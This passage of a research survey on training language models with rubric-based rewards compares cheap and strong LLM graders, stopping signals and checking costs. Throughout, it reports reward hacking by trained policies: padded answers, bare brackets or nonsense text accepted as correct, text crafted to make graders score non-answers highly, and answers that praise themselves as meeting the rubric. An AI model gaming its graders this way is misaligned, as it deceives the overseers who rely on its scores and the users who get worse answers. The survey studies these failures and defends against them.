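Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups.

| Error | Share of cases | Example with the bicarbonate question |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It recommends 150 milliequivalents but doesn't say over what time |
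| The grader reads something into the answer | 34.6% | It gives a low first dose, and the grader infers the reason for it |
| The grader accepts something merely related | 29.4% | It advises caution with the dose, which counts as explaining partial correction |

The examples are invented, but the first row shows the most common specific error. In 32.9% of all cases, the criterion required two things and the answer included only one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test splitting such criteria in two, which would leave less room for this error but require more verdicts per rollout.

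GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

### A stopping signal that needs no grader

Checking every few steps with three expensive models costs money, and the training reward gives no warning. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts, and compute how probable each answer is with and without the rubric:

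Δ = average of [ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, rubric)]

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer sampled with the rubric in context, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Such an answer is usually less probable without the rubric, so Δ is usually negative. If the typical token has probability 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, Δ is ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. As the policy learns to give similar answers without the rubric, Δ moves toward zero.

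The method depends on the rubric-guided answers being good throughout training. They were in the weak medical run, where the panel gave them average rewards of 0.75 to 0.83 throughout, at least 0.45 more than it gave the policy's ordinary answers.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise early in training will correlate strongly anyway, so the position of the peak is a better test. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. For the 7B policy in the weak medical run, both peaked at step 250, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini was highest at the last checkpoint. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward, while stopping at the peak of the training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

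Stopping training in time only partly offsets the harm from a weak grader. At step 250, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 29.1 on HealthBench, 1.3 points higher than at step 450. That difference is about a third of its final gap to the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. Δ also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures progress toward answers guided by the same rubric. In the strong medical run, Δ improved until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained policy's answers when judging without the rubric.

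### What a stronger grader doesn't fix

That preference was lopsided. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel pairs of answers to 500 medical prompts, one from the untrained policy and one from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, explain why:

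| Quality | Untrained | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Adding another paragraph can therefore earn credit, while a false or irrelevant sentence in it usually loses none. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These changes fit the explanation that the weighting encouraged longer answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy with rebalanced rubrics to confirm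 it.

The 78.4% also depends on the panel's instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

The overall rating fell less when the training grader was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in science, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained policy.

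More evidence that the reward itself needs changing comes from Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*. They used the same medical data and policy, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training grader because it agreed best with three frontier models among five candidates. They call the usual rubric reward *recall*, R, and add *precision*, P, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The new reward is high only if both are:

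r = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5.4 then evaluated the policies. The last column shows how often it preferred their answers to the untrained policy's, judging without the rubric.

| Reward | Rubric score | Sentences necessary and correct | Characters per answer | Preferred to untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Usual rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
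| Usual reward plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Recall and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria, which required an answer with no padding and no false claims, hardly helped. All the trained policies had the same grader, so the increase from 3.1% to 68.0% came from changing the reward formula. The change also lowers the policy's rubric score by about 3 points and makes every rollout more expensive to grade, because the grader has to match sentences to criteria and check each sentence for errors.

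### Graders that tested well and failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. A program first checked each final answer against the known one, and a 1.5B grader then rechecked the answers the program had rejected, to find correct ones written in an unexpected form.

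With an ordinary reasoning model as the second grader, the policy's average over six benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the program alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that grader. On fixed answers, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. In training, though, the policy's reward jumped after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o, checking the same policy, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The policy had learned to submit a single bracket or a string of meaningless text, which the grader accepted. With this grader, the policy reached a best average of 55.6 and collapsed soon afterwards.

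Huang and colleagues tried 13 such tricks on a range of graders, and many of them also worked on the untuned 1.5B model. That model was not exploited during its training run, perhaps because the policy never produced the tricks. Almost none of them worked on a fine-tuned 3B grader that gives its verdict without reasoning, and a policy trained with that grader showed no sign of exploiting it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came to a different result on whether graders should reason when the prompts are open-ended. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores from 0 to 9. Some of these graders gave the score immediately, while others first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. The researchers then used the graders to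 train three small policies for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Training grader | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | What GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies did |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 0.897 | rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, with reasoning | 0.859 | kept rising |
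| 8B, with reasoning | 0.893 | kept rising |

The 4B reasoning grader agreed with the standard slightly less than the 14B grader did, yet the policies trained with it seemed far better. Among graders that didn't reason, a larger one only raised the policies' peak and delayed the collapse that followed. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning grader peaked higher than those trained with the 1.7B grader that didn't reason, but they still declined afterward.

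The 4B grader's success was largely illusory. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the highest-scoring policy trained with it and found that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. Instead, it wrote text that misled graders into treating a non-answer as correct. This worked on GPT-OSS-120B, even after the researchers rewrote that grader's instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader for a widely used benchmark, where this 8B policy scored above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing.

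A likely reason is that the training grader had learned its reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B and shared that model's weaknesses. Policies trained against graders without access to that reasoning fooled only their training grader, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Either way, a strong second grader's scores can rise when the answers aren't improving, and this can go unnoticed if nobody reads them.

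Reasoning also made grading much slower. The 8B grader wrote 982 tokens per score on average. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave the reasoning graders 32 GPUs, as many as the policy had. Versions of the 8B grader that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens trained worse policies, and the 43-token version led to the most exploitation.

Differences between the two studies could explain why reasoning hurt in one and seemed to help in the other. Huang and colleagues had graders compare a short answer with a known one, which takes little reasoning, and their robust grader was twice the size of the fragile one. Nobody has compared graders with and without reasoning on rubric criteria in a run this long.

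### How long exploitation takes to appear

With an ordinary grader, it's hard to say when exploitation begins, because many small errors mix together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known error. This is the experiment with built-in biases that Gupta and Joshi's survey describes. A grader scores each answer normally, and a second one adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature:

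reward = normal score + 0.5 × bonus

The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of detailed instructions and one of HealthBench conversations, for a total of eight settings. They defined the start of exploitation as the step at which the bonus clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in top-scoring answers.

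They also used the first 60 steps to compute an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Benchmark score | Score without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
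| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The policy found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, because ordinary training was making the feature more common anyway. Egashira and colleagues had seen a similar link between a trigger and the quality of the answers that contain it. Exploitation never appeared in the two remaining settings, probably because the features were too rare for the policy to produce by chance.

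Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets and did the most damage, leaving the policy well below its untrained scores of 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on HealthBench. A trial run of 100 steps would have missed four of the six cases. Once exploitation began, the share of answers containing the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

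A general benchmark can fail to detect this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, some of the damaged policies scored as well as those trained without the bonus.

These step counts don't transfer directly to other runs. A fixed bonus for one easily recognized feature is easier to exploit than a real grader's scattered errors, and all of these runs used the same small policy.

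### Why GPT-4o-mini did well in another study

The results from Mahmoud and colleagues seem to contradict those of Liu, Harrington and colleagues, whose *Judging the Judges* compared single graders on medical questions. There, GPT-4o-mini trained the best policy, with 33.9 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B with 32.2. Those are the same two graders in the opposite order. The two studies differ in almost everything else:

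| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Liu, Harrington and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Reward | One verdict per criterion | One rating for the whole rubric |
| Criteria per rubric | about 26 | about 7 |
| Limit on answer length in training | 2,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Training steps | about 475 | 100 |
| Rollouts graded in one run | about 1 million | 6,400 |
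| HealthBench grader | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini, then GLM-5.3-Flash |

The choice of evaluation grader explains part of the conflict. GPT-4o-mini was the grader for both training and evaluating one of the policies. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the evaluation grader, that policy scored 30.8 and fell behind the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1. It would also fall behind the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B if that policy lost less than 1.4 points under GLM-5.3-Flash.

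Training length probably matters as well. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policies trained with the two graders were level on HealthBench at step 50 and only about a point apart at step 100. By step 50, each policy had already produced about 100,000 rollouts, some 16 times as many as in the other study's entire run. So neither study provides good evidence that GPT-4o-mini is worse over the length of training they both cover, and the difference appeared only later. The effect of training length is still an inference, because steps and rollouts aren't equivalent across such different setups, and nobody has continued the shorter run to see whether the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini declines.

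The form of the reward may also matter. When the grader gives a separate verdict on each criterion, every vague sentence it accepts earns a definite amount, whereas a single rating may also reflect padding or mistakes elsewhere in the answer. The pattern across studies is consistent with this explanation. Fan and Yoon used GPT-4o-mini with separate credit for each criterion and saw their panel's scores fall, while Gunjal and colleagues used it for a single rating and got their best policy. But both studies that favor GPT-4o-mini also used it for evaluation, so we can't separate the effect of the reward's form from the effect of having the same model train and evaluate the policy. No one has compared the two forms using this grader and an independent evaluation.

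The policy is a less likely explanation. The exploitation rate rose just as much in 14B and 32B policies, so size alone doesn't seem to matter, but all three policies came from the Qwen2.5 family and had already learned to follow instructions. It is untested whether a base model such as Qwen3-4B-Base exploits GPT-4o-mini more slowly. The effects of shorter rubrics and of the tighter limit on answer length, which leaves less room for padding, are also untested.

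Training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader can also produce real gains. In the self-distillation study by Rezaei and colleagues, policies trained this way also improved when scored by GPT-5.4, an independent grader. The researchers kept the best version of each policy, so their results would not have shown a late decline like the one in the weak medical run.

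## Cheap graders for training, strong graders for checking

A cheap grader can improve a policy for hundreds of steps and then start to make it worse, while the training reward keeps rising. A common arrangement therefore has a strong model write the rubrics before training, a cheap grader apply them at every step, and a stronger grader score the policy's answers at a few checkpoints.

### Who does which part

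It makes sense to pay for a strong model to write the rubrics because the grader uses each one many times. Bhattarai and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write rubrics for about 100,000 questions based on scientific and technical documents. In training, GPT-OSS-20B applied the same rubric to all 32 rollouts for a question, so a mistake in the rubric would have affected all 32 rewards.

The strong model also made grading easier. Each criterion came with required elements, expected keywords and a way to verify them. The grader also had the source passage, which the policy was not given, so it could check answers against the passage instead of relying on its own knowledge.

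This run left out the third part of the arrangement. GPT-OSS-20B also scored the policy on held-out questions, where the average rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. The gain on new questions shows that the policy didn't just memorize the training set, but another grader might not find the same improvement, because a habit that earns undeserved credit from one grader can do so on question after question. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this. Their more independent evidence comes from benchmarks with known answers, where the gains ranged from 0.9 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) to 8.7 points on the main GPQA set.

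*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used separate graders for training and evaluation. Its method, GEAR, gives an answer less credit for meeting one criterion if the answer fails another that the first depends on. For example, an answer earns less for using evidence well if it gets the facts wrong. The rubrics came from existing benchmarks. Qwen3-8B graded the rollouts, with up to four criteria per request, so an average HealthBench rubric, which has 11.5 criteria, took about three requests. One machine ran the grader and seven trained the policy.

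A GEAR run has 350 steps of 896 rollouts, or 313,600 in total. Qwen3-32B scored only the answers to the validation prompts, at most 650 of them, after training ended. A single check at the end can show whether the final policy is better than another method's, but not whether an earlier version of the same policy was better.

### What checking costs

Repeated checks are affordable because they need far fewer answers than training does. Suppose that the illustrative run from the first section stops at 12 checkpoints, one every 25 steps, and that three strong graders each score the policy's answers to 300 test prompts:

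300 prompts × 12 checkpoints × 3 graders = 10,800 whole-rubric calls

That is 7% of the 153,600 whole-rubric calls in training. The next table uses the autumn 2026 list prices from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the cheap grader and GPT-5.6 Terra as the strong one. It assumes that all three strong graders cost as much as Terra.

| Work | Whole-rubric calls | Price level | Cost |
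|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the cheap grader | 153,600 | Luna | $200 |
| Checking with one strong grader | 3,600 | Terra | $47 |
| Checking with three strong graders | 10,800 | Terra | $140 |
| Training with a strong grader | 153,600 | Terra | $1,997 |

Checking makes up 7% of the calls but costs 70% as much as the training verdicts, because each call is ten times as expensive. The total of $340 is still about a sixth of the cost of training with Terra. Reasoning would raise the cost of checking to $866 if the strong graders wrote 700 extra tokens per criterion, about as many as Gemini 3.8 Flash used in the tests described earlier.

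Checks don't have to slow the run down. The trainer can save a copy of the policy and continue training while the copy is checked, since the next update doesn't depend on the result. The checks add only 3,600 test answers to the 153,600 rollouts.

A check on 300 prompts can still miss a small decline. In the training demonstration in *Autorubric*, the average score on 81 prompts changed by 0.039, and the reported effect size implies that the change varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.15. With the same spread, 300 prompts give a 95% margin of error of

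1.96 × 0.15 / √300 = 0.017

for the change between two checkpoints. In the weak medical run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the panel's reward fell by only about 0.02 over 200 steps. A team would probably notice such a decline only as a trend over several checkpoints.

### Choosing the training grader with a pilot

Before training, a team can compare candidate graders on a small set of answers. Ryu and colleagues tested five candidates on 40 answers from the untrained policy. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The candidates had to make five types of judgment, because the experiments compared several kinds of reward:

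- whether an answer meets a criterion
- which of two answers is better overall
- whether a sentence is necessary
- whether a sentence is factually correct
- how much a sentence must contribute to the rubric to count as necessary (the threshold).

The table shows each candidate's correlation with the standard, rounded to two decimals.

| Candidate | Criterion met | Better answer | Necessary | Correct | Threshold | Average |
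|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Ryu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest average (0.714). It beat the 122B model almost entirely because it was better at judging factual correctness. Only the first column matters for an ordinary rubric reward, and the 122B model scored slightly higher there. A pilot should therefore test the judgments that the reward will use.

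No candidate grader in the pilot judged the necessity of sentences well, with correlations of at most 0.58. Ryu and colleagues therefore stopped asking for that judgment directly, which improved the grading without a larger model. In their final method, the grader matches sentences to criteria, and each criterion's credit is divided among the matching sentences. When they deleted the sentences this method marked as unnecessary, the rubric score barely fell until 40% of all sentences were gone. With the direct question, the score fell steadily from the start.

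Forty answers are too few to separate similar candidates. If each answer contributes one verdict on which of two answers is better, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.73 to 0.92, which covers all five candidates. A larger sample costs little. With calls like those in the illustrative run, three graders at Terra's price would cost about $1.60 for 40 answers and $39 for 1,000.

The pilot's main weakness is that all its answers come from the untrained policy, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Training changes the answers and favors those the grader overrates, as happened with GPT-4o-mini in the weak medical run. A better pilot would add answers from a late checkpoint of an earlier run, or answers edited to remove what a criterion asks for, as in Fan and Yoon's test. It would also include several answers per prompt, because GRPO only compares answers that share a prompt.

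Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by training a policy with every candidate grader, after comparing the graders with human experts. This tests the quality of the trained model directly, but it requires a full training run per grader. A team could run the cheap pilot first and then train with only the two best graders.

### Problems with the checks

The most common mistake is to evaluate a model with the same grader that gave the rewards in training. In the *Autorubric* demonstration, Gemini 3 Flash gave the rewards for training Qwen3-4B to follow detailed instructions and also graded the evaluation. The score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of 0.039. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers from the same two versions of the policy, the gain was only 0.023 and was not statistically significant. The number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 under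 Gemini but only from 25 to 26 under GPT-5.4-mini.

The change of grader may not explain all of this difference. The trained version was the best of ten checkpoints on those 81 prompts, so luck probably raised its first score. Generating new answers would remove some of that luck even if Gemini graded them again. To isolate the effect of the grader, a team has to give both graders the same saved answers. It should also choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report the score on another.

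*RuACT* describes a cleaner test, with Qwen3-32B as the training grader and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the main evaluation grader. Qwen3.7-Max then regraded the same saved answers. The table gives the average score over four test sets for ordinary GRPO and for the full RuACT method.

| Policy | Training method | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 45.04 | 44.16 |
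| | RuACT | 47.17 | 46.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 56.52 | 55.95 |
| | RuACT | 59.12 | 58.62 |

RuACT's lead hardly changed, at 2.1 points for the smaller policy under both graders and 2.6 or 2.7 points for the larger one, depending on the grader. Smaller differences were less stable. With the 4B policy on science questions, a method that reweights the criteria scored 0.2 points above GRPO under DeepSeek and 1.1 points below it under Qwen. Switching the grader from DeepSeek to Qwen also raised the score of GRPO's 4B policy by 3.9 points on RaR-Medicine but lowered it by 2.0 points on HealthBench, so a score from one grader can't serve as a baseline for a score from another. RuACT's comparison used one random seed, so its lead may partly reflect a lucky training run, which regrading can't correct for.

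Two graders from the same family may share weaknesses, so their agreement is less reassuring. Lv and colleagues used Qwen3 models for both graders in their main results, so they also evaluated the policies with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, Gemini on PLawBench and a specialized model on WritingBench. The table shows GEAR's gain in points over an ordinary rubric reward, calculated from their results for two policies with three training runs each.

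| Benchmark | Gain with Qwen3-32B | Gain with the other grader |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| WritingBench | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| PLawBench | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The gains shrank by about a tenth. In a further experiment, Lv and colleagues replaced Qwen in every grading role, including training, and GEAR still gained 5.9 points. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people chose GEAR's answer in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

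The instructions to the evaluation grader can matter as much as the choice of model. Ryu and colleagues used two prompts to measure how often the grader preferred a trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's. For their main method, the rate was 68.0% with the first prompt and 84.8% with the second. For a variant that writes extra criteria before training, it was 20.7% and 88.6%. Because the prompt changed which method came out ahead, a team should settle on the wording before it sees any results.

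Providers can also retire evaluation graders. After *QUBRIC*'s first evaluation grader, Claude Sonnet 4, was retired, Zhang and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 for their later analyses. A team that has saved its old answers can regrade them with the replacement and still compare them with new ones. Running an open-weight grader on the team's own hardware avoids the problem.

### When the graders diverge

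A gap between the training grader's score and the strong grader's isn't a problem in itself, since a lenient grader gives higher scores from the start. What matters is how the gap changes. Let S be the strong grader's average score, and treat its verdicts as correct. If the training grader's errors affect all answers alike, its own average should be about

T = b + (a − b) × S

The pilot provides a, the share of met criteria that the training grader accepts, and b, the share of unmet criteria that it accepts. With a = 0.90 and b = 0.30, a strong-grader score S of 0.30 predicts a training-grader score T of 0.48, and an S of 0.50 predicts a T of 0.60. The gap between the scores should therefore shrink as the policy improves, from 0.18 to 0.10 in this example. If the training grader gives 0.75 when the strong grader gives 0.50, the policy is probably exploiting grading errors that didn't appear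 in the pilot. Both graders need to score the same test answers for this comparison, which adds 3,600 calls to the cheap grader, or about $5 with Luna.

The next step is to read some of the answers on which the graders disagree and then regrade a sample, which may not require a better model. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. Before reinforcement learning, one policy had been trained on finished answers written by a larger model that was given the rubric. The other had been trained on its own answers, using next-token probabilities from the larger model, which was also given the rubric.

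After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the first policy often praised its own answers instead of improving them. One answer to a physics question claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric's criteria, and it received a perfect score. A search for phrases like these flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues regraded the flagged answers with the same grader, this time telling it not to give credit for such claims. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

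The stricter instructions worked because Wang and colleagues had already identified the trick. A phrase search would not have found answers that earned false credit in other ways. For their final comparison, they used a more general defense. GPT-4o-mini had to quote the text that met each content criterion, and the researchers checked the quotes against the answer. A team could add the same requirement to its training grader, which would then produce more output tokens.

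If regrading confirms the problem, the simplest response is to stop training and keep the checkpoint that the strong grader scored highest. Frequent checks make this possible, and the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader, can help locate the peak between checks. Stopping gives up any further improvement that a better grader might have produced.

A team can also return to the best checkpoint and continue with a stronger grader. In the illustrative run, using Luna for the first 200 steps and Terra for the last 100 would cost about $799, compared with $1,997 for Terra throughout. There seems to be little or no published evidence on how well this works. A policy that has already learned to exploit the cheap grader might keep some of that behavior, so switching before the scores diverge would be safer.

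The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose method changes the training signal partway but not the grader. The policy first learns from a larger model's probabilities, which requires no grader calls, and then goes through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B. A 7B policy trained this way scored 67.3% on HealthBench, compared with 58.3% for reinforcement learning alone. This suggests that a run can skip grading at first and still benefit from it later, but it doesn't show that a cheap grader would prepare the policy as well as the larger model did.

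A run can also mix graders. The RaRE method described earlier uses two graders on every rollout from the start, while cascades, which pass uncertain cases to a stronger grader, have mostly been tested on fixed answers. A simpler version would send one group in twenty to the strong grader. In the illustrative run, this would take 7,680 calls and cost about $100 at Terra's price. The strong grader should score whole groups, because otherwise rollouts scored by a strict grader would be compared with rollouts scored by a lenient one. Its scores would probably be more useful for spotting problems with the rewards than for correcting them, since the cheap grader would still determine 95% of the rewards.

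None of these changes helps if the rubric itself is flawed, so at least one check should have graders compare answers without seeing the rubric, as the panel did for the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. If the graders prefer the untrained policy's answers, the team needs to change the rubric or the reward formula.
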